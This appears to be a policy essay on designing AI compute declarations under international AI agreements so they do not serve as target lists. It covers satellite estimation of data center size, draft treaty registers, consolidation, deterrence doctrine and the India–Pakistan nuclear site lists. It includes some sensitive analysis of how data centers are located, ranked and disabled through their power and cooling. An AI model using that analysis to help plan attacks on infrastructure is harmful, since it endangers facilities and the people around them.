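# Designing AI compute declarations to limit their value for targeting

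## What a compute declaration reveals, and to whom

A compute declaration is a state's formal statement, under an international agreement, of the AI chips and data centers it has. Researchers have drafted several agreements that would limit the development of advanced AI. Most would do this by controlling hardware, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips running together in buildings that inspectors can visit. A full declaration would list each site's address or coordinates, the number and type of its chips, its owner and operator, and the electrical power it can draw.

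The inspectorate is the body that receives declarations and checks them on site. Counterparts are the other parties to the agreement. A counterpart wants assurance that the declaring state is complying, but it may also be the state most likely to attack the declared sites.

Negotiators can limit what a declaration reveals in several ways. A state could declare a national total without addresses, or name only regions. It could give the list only to the inspectorate, publish it late, or use tiered release, giving different audiences different amounts of the same declaration. It could also publish a commitment, a short cryptographic value that fixes a hidden statement so that nobody can change it. The state could later reveal the statement, a step called an opening, so that others can check it against the commitment. Each method withholds information from honest checkers as well as attackers,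 so its value depends on how much of that information attackers don't already have.

### Why an agreement needs a list

An agreement could in principle omit declarations, but each party would then have to search for the others' chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) show in *How to Catch a GPU* how large that search would be. They split enforcement into three jobs: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, steering newly made chips into monitored buildings, and finding chips that already exist elsewhere. Only a few companies can make the key parts of an advanced AI chip, so an inspectorate could follow new chips from the factory. The existing stock is harder to track. It came to about 20 million frontier AI chips in the count they use, and they expect most of it to enter the monitored system when governments join and declare it. Satellites, informants and electricity records would then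 have to find only the remainder.

A declaration can be incorrect or incomplete. It is correct if what the state declares is true, which an inspector tests by going to the site and counting what is there. It is complete if it omits nothing the state should have declared. Visits to declared sites cannot establish completeness, because inspectors would not be sent to a building the state left off the list.

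To judge whether a declaration is complete, everyone depends on cross-checks, which compare it with information that the declaring state did not supply. One source is chip sales, which can be used to trace most chips to an owner but often not to a building. Another is national technical means, the arms-control term for the satellites and other remote intelligence that a state uses to observe another state. When a cross-check turns up a suspicious building, a party can ask for a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a place that it suspects of holding something undeclared.

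### Four things an attacker could learn

Exposure is how much a declaration adds to an attacker's ability to find, rank or damage sites. Declaring the address of a campus that the press has already covered widely therefore creates almost no exposure.

Location is the obvious item. With coordinates, an attacker can skip the search.

Chip counts and owners' names help an attacker rank targets. An attacker who can hit five sites out of forty wants the five that hold most of the computing power, or perhaps the one that runs a military program. With only a list of addresses, the attacker would have to guess which sites those are. Chip counts without addresses would help only someone who could match the counts to buildings.

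Power figures and site plans could help an attacker disable a data center. The attacker need not reach the chips, because losing the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). A single number for a site's power capacity is fairly harmless, but the diagrams that inspectors would want before a visit are much riskier to disclose.

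The value of completeness to an attacker is easier to overlook. An attacker who has found thirty sites does not know whether there are thirty or fifty. That doubt may be enough to deter an attempt to destroy a rival's whole AI capacity in one strike, because any sites the attacker missed could carry on. A declaration that inspectors have certified as complete removes the doubt. Completeness, which the agreement needs most from a declaration, is therefore also what the planner of such a strike would most want.

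### Data centers as targets

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that in September the company concluded it could not restore the data and resources hosted only at two of the three. According to Brookings, Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard picked the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. If so, the attackers chose that target based on how it was used, and a detailed declaration could reveal the same information about other data centers.

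In October Ukrainian drones struck three of the six data centers of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Kyiv called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, reported that two of the sites shut down completely, one of which reportedly housed two of the company's three supercomputers for training AI. Their American chips will be hard for Russia to replace. Days later Ukraine hit an unfinished data center belonging to the bank Sberbank.

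None of these attackers had a compute declaration. Large commercial sites, at least, already face a high risk of attack, however an agreement handles declarations.

### What anyone can already see

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, publishes a catalog of large AI data centers. Its *Methodology* estimates that the catalog covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten, using an earlier version, put the coverage at 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, and *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) put it at roughly 27% of deployed computing power for July. Chips and computing power are not quite the same measure, but the catalog's share has clearly grown fast.

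Epoch AI's entries look much like lines in a declaration. The entry for Colossus 2 in Memphis, the site with the most computing power, lists the owner, a power capacity of 946 megawatts (MW) and about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the AI computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The unit makes it possible to total the capacity of chips of different makes.

The group's analysts mostly estimate a data center's computing capacity from its exterior. They find a possible site in news reports, permits or satellite images, and confirm it by three features that warehouses and factories rarely combine: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They then count the cooling units and fans, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and convert that into the power available to the computers. They divide this by the power needed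 for each chip and its share of the server to estimate the number of chips. The power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Permit files can add the blueprints, the planned number of buildings and the owner's name.

Outsiders can estimate the size of a data center even in a closed political system. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to estimate the size of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia at up to 286 MW, with about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

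Small sites are harder to find by satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at roughly 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size has cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which is unusual for a building of perhaps 2,000 square meters. A 1 MW site has the same rooftop chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and a 100 kW site fits in a 12-meter container. The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes largely from one open-source image classifier, which detected every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. The limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten write that deliberate concealment could still hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

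Other analysts use a higher threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mainly covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings or city blocks. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious external cooling. So 10 MW is best treated as the minimum size at which a determined searcher can usually find an unconcealed site.

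Images of the big sites also do not show the chips inside, and the arrangement between a building's owner and the AI company renting it is often secret. Outsiders can therefore rank sites by size far more reliably than they can tell what each site is used for.

### Who lacks what

Attackers differ in which of these gaps they need to fill. To judge a declaration, it is enough to consider three kinds of attacker: a rival state with satellites, a sabotage team (a few trained people sent or hired by a government), and a terrorist group with no state support.

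| Information | Rival state with satellites | Sabotage team | Terrorist group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where sites are | Has the large ones; lacks some at or below about 10 MW | Gets what its sponsor has | Has the famous ones; lacks the rest |
| Which matter most | Can estimate size; often lacks the user and purpose | Gets a target from its sponsor | Lacks a ranking, but a well-known name may do |
| How to disable them | Sees outdoor power and cooling; lacks the interior | Lacks the interior layout and guard routines, and needs them | Lacks most of it |
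| Whether the list is complete | Lacks it, and needs it for a strike on everything | Has no need of it | Has no need of it |

The sorting is rough, and a rich terrorist group that buys commercial satellite images would belong closer to the first column. Still, the sorting separates dangers that are usually grouped under the phrase "target list". Publication mainly helps the terrorist group, which has no other way to learn about obscure sites. A leak of site plans from the inspectorate helps saboteurs. The rival state gains most from the certificate of completeness and from learning about the small sites, and as a counterpart it may be entitled to both.

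### The trade-off between assurance and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) offers a general explanation of why states resist this kind of openness. It models a state that might arm in secret and a rival that watches it. If the state stays closed, the rival must rely on its own intelligence to detect cheating. Admitting inspectors or handing over reports makes detection more likely, but it can also improve the rival's prospects in a war. Inspectors may include spies who collect "targeting intelligence for limited strikes", and the rival may infer more from voluntary reports than the state meant to reveal.

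A deal with cooperative monitoring must therefore satisfy two conditions at once. Detection has to be likely enough that secret arming does not pay, which sets a minimum, τ_min. And openness must not hand the rival so much military advantage that attacking becomes worth more to it than keeping the deal, which sets a maximum, τ_max. A deal is possible only if

τ_min ≤ τ_max.

The minimum rises when cheating would succeed quickly or greatly shift the balance of power. The maximum, τ_max, falls when monitoring reveals more militarily useful information. If monitoring revealed no such information, a deal would always exist in this model, however strong the temptation to cheat and even if monitoring were imperfect. This result is the best theoretical reason to care about a declaration's format. A format that reveals less militarily useful information while keeping the same chance of detection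 raises τ_max, and may open a gap between the two limits where there was none.

The paper describes how Britain resisted inspections of its forces between the world wars partly because, as the Admiralty wrote in 1932, some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and safety depended on other countries not knowing. A total can therefore be sensitive even if it reveals no locations. The paper also discusses Iraq after the Gulf War, where inspectors had to enter the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and question the office that guarded him, while the CIA reportedly used inspection teams to help people plotting a coup. Iraq obstructed the inspections although it had suspended its weapons programs by 1996.

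The negotiations over intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s went better. The United States first asked for inspections anywhere at any time, then found it could not accept them at its own factories. The two governments settled on narrower procedures, including the use of a sensor at a missile plant to show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

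Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be milder where civilian firms own the sites and much about them is already public, which suggests that data centers in an open society should be an easy case. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies their argument to AI and is less hopeful, because one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. Daley imagines a deal in which the United States and China each declare their large training runs in advance. A monitor could learn how fast a state can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which facilities do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organizes its work. The other side can also store what it receives and analyze it later with better AI, so a state has to allow for inferences that nobody can draw yet.

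Daley's main claim is that these problems reinforce each other. Fear of such inferences leads a state to restrict what it hands over. That leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the deal use to demand stricter checks, and stricter checks revive the original fear. As a partial remedy, Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that monitoring should separate the fact of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state should be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Daley says it is still conjecture whether this can work against a hostile government. The argument is mainly about monitoring what chips do, which is more intrusive than listing the buildings that house them, so a declaration by itself should set off a weaker version of this cycle. It would still set off some version, because a list that nobody can check invites demands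 for more.

### State A and the three tests

This section compares ways of declaring compute using an invented country, State A, whose five regions have identical holdings. Each chip counts as one H100-equivalent and needs about one kilowatt, so the sites draw roughly 200, 50 or 10 MW, depending on their size.

| Chips per site | Sites in each region | Sites in the country | Chips in the country | Share of capacity |
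|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1 | 5 | 1,000,000 | 57% |
| 50,000 | 2 | 10 | 500,000 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 25 | 250,000 | 14% |
| All sites | 8 | 40 | 1,750,000 | 100% |

In the test violation, State A puts 50,000 additional chips in five undeclared sites of 10,000 each, all in one region. This raises the region's actual total from 350,000 chips to 400,000 and the national total by just under 3%. Adding up outside estimates for each site cannot reveal a discrepancy of that size, because an error of a factor of 1.4 at one 200,000-chip site could amount to 80,000 chips, which is more than the violation itself.

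State A also shows that keeping locations secret may protect little. If rivals can find the fifteen larger sites anyway, secrecy protects only the twenty-five small ones, which hold about 14% of capacity. Those 250,000 chips still matter, because they would be all that remained of State A's declared stock after a successful strike on the other fifteen sites. But hiding the small sites also makes State A's violation harder to detect. Suppose a counterpart spots one of the five undeclared buildings by satellite. With a full list of addresses, it can see that the building is missing and ask for a challenge inspection. Without the addresses, it can't tell that building from the declared small sites nearby.

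Three tests apply to every design. Verifiability is whether the inspectorate can establish that a declaration is correct and complete, and in particular whether it would find the 50,000 chips. How small a violation the inspectors must be able to catch is a political choice, as Daley stresses, and State A fixes one figure so that every design faces the same requirement. Cross-checking is whether counterparts and outside researchers, who may never enter a site, can compare the declaration with chip sales, satellite images or other information that State A did not supply. Exposure is what the declaration reveals to each kind of attacker beyond what they could already learn from satellites, permits and news reports.

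## Site lists in the draft AI agreements of 2025 and 2026

Two of the most detailed plans for a US–Chinese agreement on AI would have each government tell the other where its AI chips are. Together they form the full-disclosure baseline for judging any design that reveals less.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty of fifteen articles with commentary. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The other plan, Plan A, comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, in which the two governments hold superintelligence back until 2040. Its authors offer the plan as a recommendation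 rather than a prediction. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports that they give it a 3 to 15% chance of happening.

### What states would declare

Under Article V of the draft treaty, each party would have 120 days to send a register of its "covered chip clusters" to a new inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body. A covered cluster is any set of chips totalling more than 16 H100-equivalents that share a building or a fast network. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The party would update the register at least every 90 days, and would announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working ones until the inspectorate had overseen their destruction.

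The required items do not include owners' names, power capacity or floor plans, although inspectors with continuous access to a site would soon learn them.

The threshold of 16 comes from a calculation about training. The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval for those above 10²². Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. To reach the lower limit, sixteen of them would need

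10²² ÷ (16 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or 7.3 days. The upper limit would take a hundred times as long, about two years, which makes a banned run on unmonitored chips impractical. But this threshold also takes the register far below anything a satellite could find, since three eight-chip servers in one building are already a covered cluster.

Plan A, a scenario in which the deal comes in 2029, starts with purchases. According to Hamamoto, the owners of large data centers and their suppliers, including chip factories, publicly declare their big purchases and sales. The requirement first applies to companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million. Within a year it applies to every company with more than 0.001% of the world's computing power, by then about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Analysts from many countries study the lists, and each side sends inspectors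 to the other's infrastructure. Purchase records don't give addresses, but the deal is meant to supply those too. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes one of its steps as establishing "common knowledge of the location of all existing chips".

### Who would see the register

Article X of the draft treaty obliges the inspectorate to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets. After a challenge inspection, the inspectors may pass on only information relevant to the agreement. A later paragraph removes much of this protection by requiring the inspectorate to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, including registers and inspection results, and forbidding it to filter or withhold any of it. The two governments best able to attack State A's sites would therefore have its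 full register, although the public and smaller countries would not see it.

Scher and colleagues propose this because they believe that neither power would settle for an international body's conclusions, so each would run its own verification from the raw data. A third country would hand its whole register to the United States and China, but no clause gives it the same right to theirs.

Negotiators could instead follow the version of the treaty that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Article X of that version has an international agency gather the information but does not require the agency to pass all of it to the United States and China. Fewer governments would then hold the full list, but each government would have to rely more on the agency's judgment.

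Scher and colleagues also sketch a path toward the treaty that begins with much smaller disclosures. First, the United States and China would exchange confidential annual reports that include the locations and capacities of data centers. Other countries would volunteer only the number of their data centers above an agreed size. Scher and colleagues treat these disclosures as a step toward the register and do not consider whether a count without locations might be enough for some purposes.

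The paper lists leaks of sensitive information among the costs of its plan. The leaks it discusses concern trade secrets, training data and whatever the chips are processing. It cites START I, the 1991 US–Soviet arms treaty, as a precedent for declaring locations. The parties to that treaty exchanged site coordinates under a classified agreement. The paper does not discuss whether the register could serve as a target list, and it offers no protection against that use, such as delayed release or approximate locations.

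### Inspections at 24 hours' notice

Any party that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. Once the treaty's Executive Council called for one, the host would have 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials from other parties could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left, which would make it very hard to remove 10,000 chips unnoticed. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the Council changed the limit, and would have to approve the inspectors.

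The weak point is that the draft treaty requires the Council to approve inspections by consensus. The Council's founding members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory or an ally's. In the book's version, a majority is enough. A veto makes a register less useful, because a country that finds an undeclared building gains little if the suspected country can block the inspection.

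### How much would stay off the list

Scher and colleagues rate how useful different methods would be to a foreign government looking for undeclared chip clusters of various sizes. Satellites and electricity monitoring are very useful at 10,000 H100-equivalents and above. At 1,000, satellites are only somewhat useful and electricity monitoring doesn't help. Neither helps below that. Sales records and whistleblowers remain very useful down to 16.

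Their timetable follows the same order. Authorities would find and start monitoring clusters above 10,000 on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The rest could take two years. Foreign inspectors might also visit every aluminum smelter, because a smelter uses about as much electricity as a large data center and could conceal one.

Plan A's supporters estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Most of these are in data centers too big to hide. The governments would find the others through customer records from companies such as Nvidia, which designs the chips, and TSMC, which makes them. New chips would be easier to track, because both countries would have auditors in the few factories that can produce them.

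The scenario uses a different number. In Hamamoto's account, each side ends the first year confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. The calculation starts with the roughly 1% of sales that investigators cannot trace to a final location, mostly because smugglers did not record their customers or because owners had retired the chips. Half of this later turns up in data centers found in satellite images. For the other half, both governments offer cash and a legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward. Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power sits in large data centers that companies could declare, but this figure describes where chips are and doesn't measure how many a suspicious rival could trace.

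Recent smuggling is a reason to doubt that the sales trail would be so reliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China through 2025 despite American export controls, roughly a third of the country's total. Smuggled chips still have to be housed in buildings, though, and some of those are probably visible from space.

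The smuggled stock also becomes a smaller share of the total as the world builds more chips. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of world computing power in the scenario, the total is about 280 million, and the 660,000 smuggled would be about 0.2% of that. But Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just on their share.

The AI Futures Project's modelers accept that some chips will stay hidden and ask what a cheater could do with them. They assume that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both sides carry out their plans competently. They estimate that China could then acquire 0.1% to 1.4% (80% interval) of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Their median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone detects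 the project later. That is more than Colossus 2, the largest site in Epoch AI's catalog, has today.

Plan A can tolerate such a gap because the declared data centers keep growing. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that a hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce an AI that could give its owner a decisive advantage. The estimate depends on how fast algorithms improve and how much of that progress reaches the hidden project. The plan therefore favors progress through more chips over progress through better algorithms, which a secret project could copy. Under this approach, a declaration can be incomplete as long as the missing part is too small to matter before the deal has served its purpose.

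### Fewer and larger sites

Both plans would also move chips. Plan A would send them to licensed data centers that Alexander calls "whitesites", where the other side's auditors can check that monitoring equipment is in place and working. The draft treaty would let data centers above 10,000 H100-equivalents stay where they are if their owners can add the required security and monitoring. Clusters below 1,000 would have to move into larger facilities, but their owners would keep the chips and use them remotely. The inspectorate could demand further consolidation if a country had too many sites to monitor.

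Consolidation makes inspection cheaper and cheating easier to recognize. One more small data center attracts no attention in a country with dozens of legitimate ones, but if the country has none, any building with the right cooling and power equipment is suspicious, even to an observer who has never seen the register.

Scher and colleagues also favor consolidation because it makes chips easier to "surveil and disable if necessary", and a government that expects to lose its chips has less reason to break the agreement. The notes to the book's version, on the website If Anyone Builds It, say more bluntly that centralization makes the chips easier to destroy. Both versions treat this vulnerability as a benefit, though a defense planner in State A would see it as a drawback.

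The size of that drawback depends on how far consolidation goes. The draft treaty would probably not require State A to consolidate its forty sites at first, because even the smallest hold 10,000 chips. Suppose the inspectorate later asked for fewer sites, and State A moved the chips from its twenty-five small sites into its five largest.

| | Forty sites | After consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| Sites to inspect | 40 | 15 |
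| Chips at each of the five largest sites | 200,000 | 250,000 |
| Share of capacity at the five largest sites | 57% | 71% |
| Declared chips left after the loss of the fifteen larger sites | 250,000 | 0 |

An attacker who could reach only five sites would now destroy 71% of State A's capacity. One who could reach fifteen would destroy all the declared chips without needing the register, because satellites can already find sites of that size. Consolidation can therefore help an attacker more than disclosing addresses does, and a state that agreed to consolidate would gain very little by keeping its register secret.

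### Chips at military sites

Militaries and intelligence agencies also own clusters above the 16-chip threshold, some of which have nothing to do with AI. Article VII of the draft treaty allows lighter inspection at sensitive facilities, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors, but it does not exempt these sites from the register. If the inspectorate shares all its records, a counterpart could see which sites have the lighter rules and infer which ones do secret work, something satellite images would not show.

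A stricter alternative would ban AI chips from sensitive military sites. A state could then declare all its chips without listing a base or admitting foreigners to one, and inspectors who found a large AI cluster on a base would know at once that it was a violation. The draft treaty contains no such ban.

Armed forces would have two objections. They want some computing power close to classified data and under their own guard. Moving military work to a commercial data center may also make that data center a target, as Iranian state media's explanation for the attack in Bahrain suggests. A ban would therefore work better for chips on a base that do ordinary work than for those that do military work.

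The two versions of the treaty differ on whether a data center should count as a military facility. Scher and colleagues write that other agreements might prefer to treat AI data centers as military facilities, given the threat they could pose. The corresponding sentence in the If Anyone Builds It notes suggests that other treaties might forbid this. Neither version tells states to build data centers away from cities. Both explain that data centers are often near cities already and that others could probably shut them down without much collateral damage.

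### The case for leaving data centers exposed

A doctrine called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, treats exposure to attack, usually a worry, as a deterrent. Its advocates expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, because they could not risk letting it succeed. The rivals could start with covert cyberattacks and escalate to strikes on data centers. Because such sabotage is relatively easy, every government can expect it and has little reason to start a race that its rivals would not let it finish. The advocates think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

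The claim that sabotage is easy has some support. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report whose authors warn that relatively cheap attacks could disable the top AI data centers for months.

If the doctrine is right, hiding sites could make conflict more likely. A government with a secret reserve of chips might think it could survive sabotage and still win the race. A rival that could not find the reserve might attack early, while the visible sites still held most of the computing power. A full register of sites would reduce both risks.

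Article XII of the draft treaty permits "Protective Actions" against anyone who is developing superintelligence or about to start. These range from cyberattacks and the seizure of chips to military strikes, which Scher and colleagues describe as a last resort. Plan A includes "mutually assured compute destruction". In Hamamoto's summary, each power builds its new data centers in a third country within easy reach of the other's forces, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese data centers, and China would destroy its own chips to keep the Americans from getting them. The roles would be reversed in Mongolia, so neither side could break the agreement and keep those chips.

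The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the doctrine's name suggests. Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that can survive a first strike and retaliate, but data centers cannot retaliate. If they are all exposed, a government may gain by striking first, since it would remove its rival's computing power and might keep its own. To deter such a strike, the rival would have to be able to hit the attacker's data centers in return or retaliate in some other way. Plan A's arrangement in Canada and Mongolia is meant to make the losses equal, but it requires each government to put its most valuable new infrastructure where its rival could capture it.

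The threat must also depend on whether State A complies. If a counterpart may attack either way, complying does not make State A safer. This is the danger behind τ_max, the upper limit on openness in Coe and Vaynman's model. On the MAIM view, the information that might lead a rival to attack also makes it easier to punish a cheater. Which effect is larger depends on what the rival wants. A government that only wants to stop superintelligence would have no reason to attack a compliant State A, but one that wants to get ahead of State A would.

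The argument also barely covers undeclared chips. State A's hiding of 50,000 chips is the violation that most needs deterring, but those chips are not on the register. Counterparts could threaten to destroy declared sites in response, which might still deter State A from hiding chips, but carrying out the threat would mean attacking compliant chips.

Even if accepted, the doctrine supports much less disclosure than either plan requires. It requires the rival, but not the public, to know where the data centers are. Withholding the addresses of State A's twenty-five small sites would also leave most of the threat intact. The doctrine is a stronger objection to building new sites underground or disguising them than to leaving small sites off a shared list.

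### Full disclosure in State A

Under the draft treaty, State A would list all forty sites and 1.75 million chips in its register. Inspectors could confirm that the entries are correct by counting chips and comparing serial numbers.

Completeness is harder, because the five undeclared sites are at the edge of what satellites can reliably find. Suppose a counterpart has a 30% chance of spotting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of finding at least one is

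1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

One would be enough to justify a challenge inspection. The true chance is probably lower, because State A would hide all five in similar ways, and a method that fooled the counterpart once would tend to keep working.

Investigators could also detect the violation through serial numbers. Manufacturers know which chips they sold to buyers in State A, and investigators could ask about any that appear neither on the register nor in the records of destroyed chips. If 98.5% of State A's actual 1.8 million chips were traceable, only 27,000 would not be, so sales records would reveal at least 23,000 of the 50,000 hidden chips. But if smuggling supplied as large a share of State A's chips as Epoch AI estimates for China, sales records might reveal none of the hidden chips.

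The two plans imply very different views of how serious this violation would be. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a single hidden site could carry out a training run at the banned limit in about 28 hours. Plan A's modelers give a median estimate of what China could divert that is thirty times what all five sites hold together, and they consider even that survivable. A counterpart that shared Scher and colleagues' view would want every address, while one that shared the modelers' view could accept a less revealing declaration.

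The United States or China could cross-check the full register about as well as any design allows, by comparing it with sales records and their own satellite images. Outside researchers would not see the register, so Epoch AI could not test it against its own catalog. Plan A's public purchase and sales records would let researchers check the companies' totals against one another, even without access to the sites.

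Most of the exposure in the same exchange falls on one side. A rival state would learn about the small sites it had missed and get exact chip counts in place of estimates. If inspectors had also vouched that the list was complete, it could plan an attack on all forty sites without wondering whether there were more. It would also learn from the transfer notices when chips were about to move.

A sabotage team sponsored by the United States or China could get the same information, but it would still lack the interior layout and guard routines unless an inspector supplied them. A terrorist group would gain nothing from the draft treaty's register unless someone leaked it. It could, however, learn from Plan A's public records which companies had bought the most chips, and then look for their buildings.

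## Coordinates given to a possible attacker: the India–Pakistan and Syrian lists

The draft treaty would give every address in State A's register to the two governments best able to bomb those sites. Governments and aid groups have given coordinates to possible attackers before, hoping to make the sites safer.

Declaring a site's location can protect it in several ways. An attacker that has the coordinates can avoid the site and cannot claim ignorance if it hits it. If the attacker has also promised to spare the site, others can cite a strike as a breach of that promise. When both sides have exchanged lists, each also risks having its own sites attacked in return. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of nuclear sites every year since 1992, and neither is known to have deliberately attacked a listed site. In Syria, hospitals gave their coordinates to Russia through the United Nations, but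 bombs kept hitting them.

### The 1988 agreement

In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an unfinished reactor in Iraq, and Pakistan began to fear that India would do the same to its uranium enrichment plants. At a meeting in Vienna in 1983, Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would answer any such attack by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai, according to Mehmood's *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (2024). The two countries' leaders publicly promised in December 1985 not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and their governments signed a written version on December 31, 1988.

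The agreement has three articles, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988) reproduces in full. Article I forbids "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a nuclear installation in the other country. The definition of an installation covers reactors, fuel plants, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and any other place with nuclear fuel or large amounts of radioactive material. Article II requires each country to tell the other the latitude and longitude of its installations every January 1, and whenever they change. Article III deals with ratification.

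The ban between India and Pakistan is broader than the laws of war. The only nuclear sites that the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions specifically protect are power stations, and the protocols list conditions under which that protection ends. *Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024) points out that the ban has no such conditions and also covers military sites.

The agreement does not provide for inspections. Pakistan wanted a clause requiring regular contacts about how the agreement was working. India suspected that these contacts would lead to inspections, and Pakistan gave up the clause to finish the draft.

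Each foreign ministry gives its list to the other country's diplomats on the same day. The governments announce the exchange but keep the lists secret. The latest exchange took place on January 1, 2026, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), less than eight months after the two countries fired missiles and drones at each other. News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) reported that it was the 35th in a row.

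### Less exact than they sound

NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* describes the lists as giving precise locations, but the only ones that have become public, from 1999, give degrees and minutes without seconds. One minute of latitude is about 1.85 km, so at Pakistan's latitude each entry places a site within an area of about 3 square kilometers.

Mehmood thinks the true uncertainty is larger, because the stated point need not be the site itself. By this account, a site may lie anywhere within 3 to 6 km of it. A circle with a radius of 6 km covers

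π × 6² ≈ 113 square kilometers.

For some sensitive installations, the governments give the coordinates of a nearby town, which leaves a wider margin of error. The evidence for this practice is weaker than the evidence that the lists omit seconds from coordinates, and nobody outside the two governments can check whether later lists use the same format.

Mehmood says this blurring makes the lists useless for targeting, which is true for someone who wants to program a missile straight from the list. But a reactor or an enrichment plant is a large, distinctive complex, and a government with satellite images could find one in 113 square kilometers fairly easily. The blurring better protects a small installation in an ordinary building.

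### What the lists leave out

Dalton (2017), in *Modernize the South Asia Nuclear Facility "Non-Attack" Agreement*, writes that analysts of the region almost take it for granted that the lists are incomplete. Some Indian and Pakistani analysts suggest that each side has left off an enrichment plant. Dalton also finds it unimaginable that either government would list its nuclear weapons storage sites, although a broad reading of the agreement's definition would cover them. Both militaries hide these sites so that the weapons could survive an attack, and the sites are probably high on the other side's target list.

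Mehmood argues that a list may omit sites, because Article II does not specify that it must include them all. This is a generous reading, since Article II requires each side to report the location of "its nuclear installations and facilities", and Article I defines these very broadly. But neither government has publicly accused the other of violating Article II, so both seem content to leave the question unresolved.

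India and Pakistan can tolerate vague lists because their agreement's purpose is protection. If India leaves a plant off its list, the main risk is to India, because the plant may lose that protection. Pakistan loses little, and the sites that India did declare are no less safe. A compute declaration also has to show that a state isn't hiding chips, so an omission would harm the other state. Vagueness has helped the India–Pakistan agreement last, but it would make a compute declaration nearly worthless.

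### Kirana Hills, May 2025

The agreement faced its hardest test in May 2025, when India and Pakistan fought for four days. India said it had struck the air base at Sargodha, near the Kirana Hills, which have long been associated with Pakistan's nuclear program. Claims soon spread on social media that India had hit a nuclear site there and caused a radiation leak. The International Atomic Energy Agency said that, based on the information it had, no nuclear facility in Pakistan had released radiation, according to Rediff's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan* (2025).

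India denied hitting the hills. The Independent quoted Air Marshal A. K. Bharti as thanking reporters for telling him that the hills held a nuclear installation and adding, "we did not know about it".

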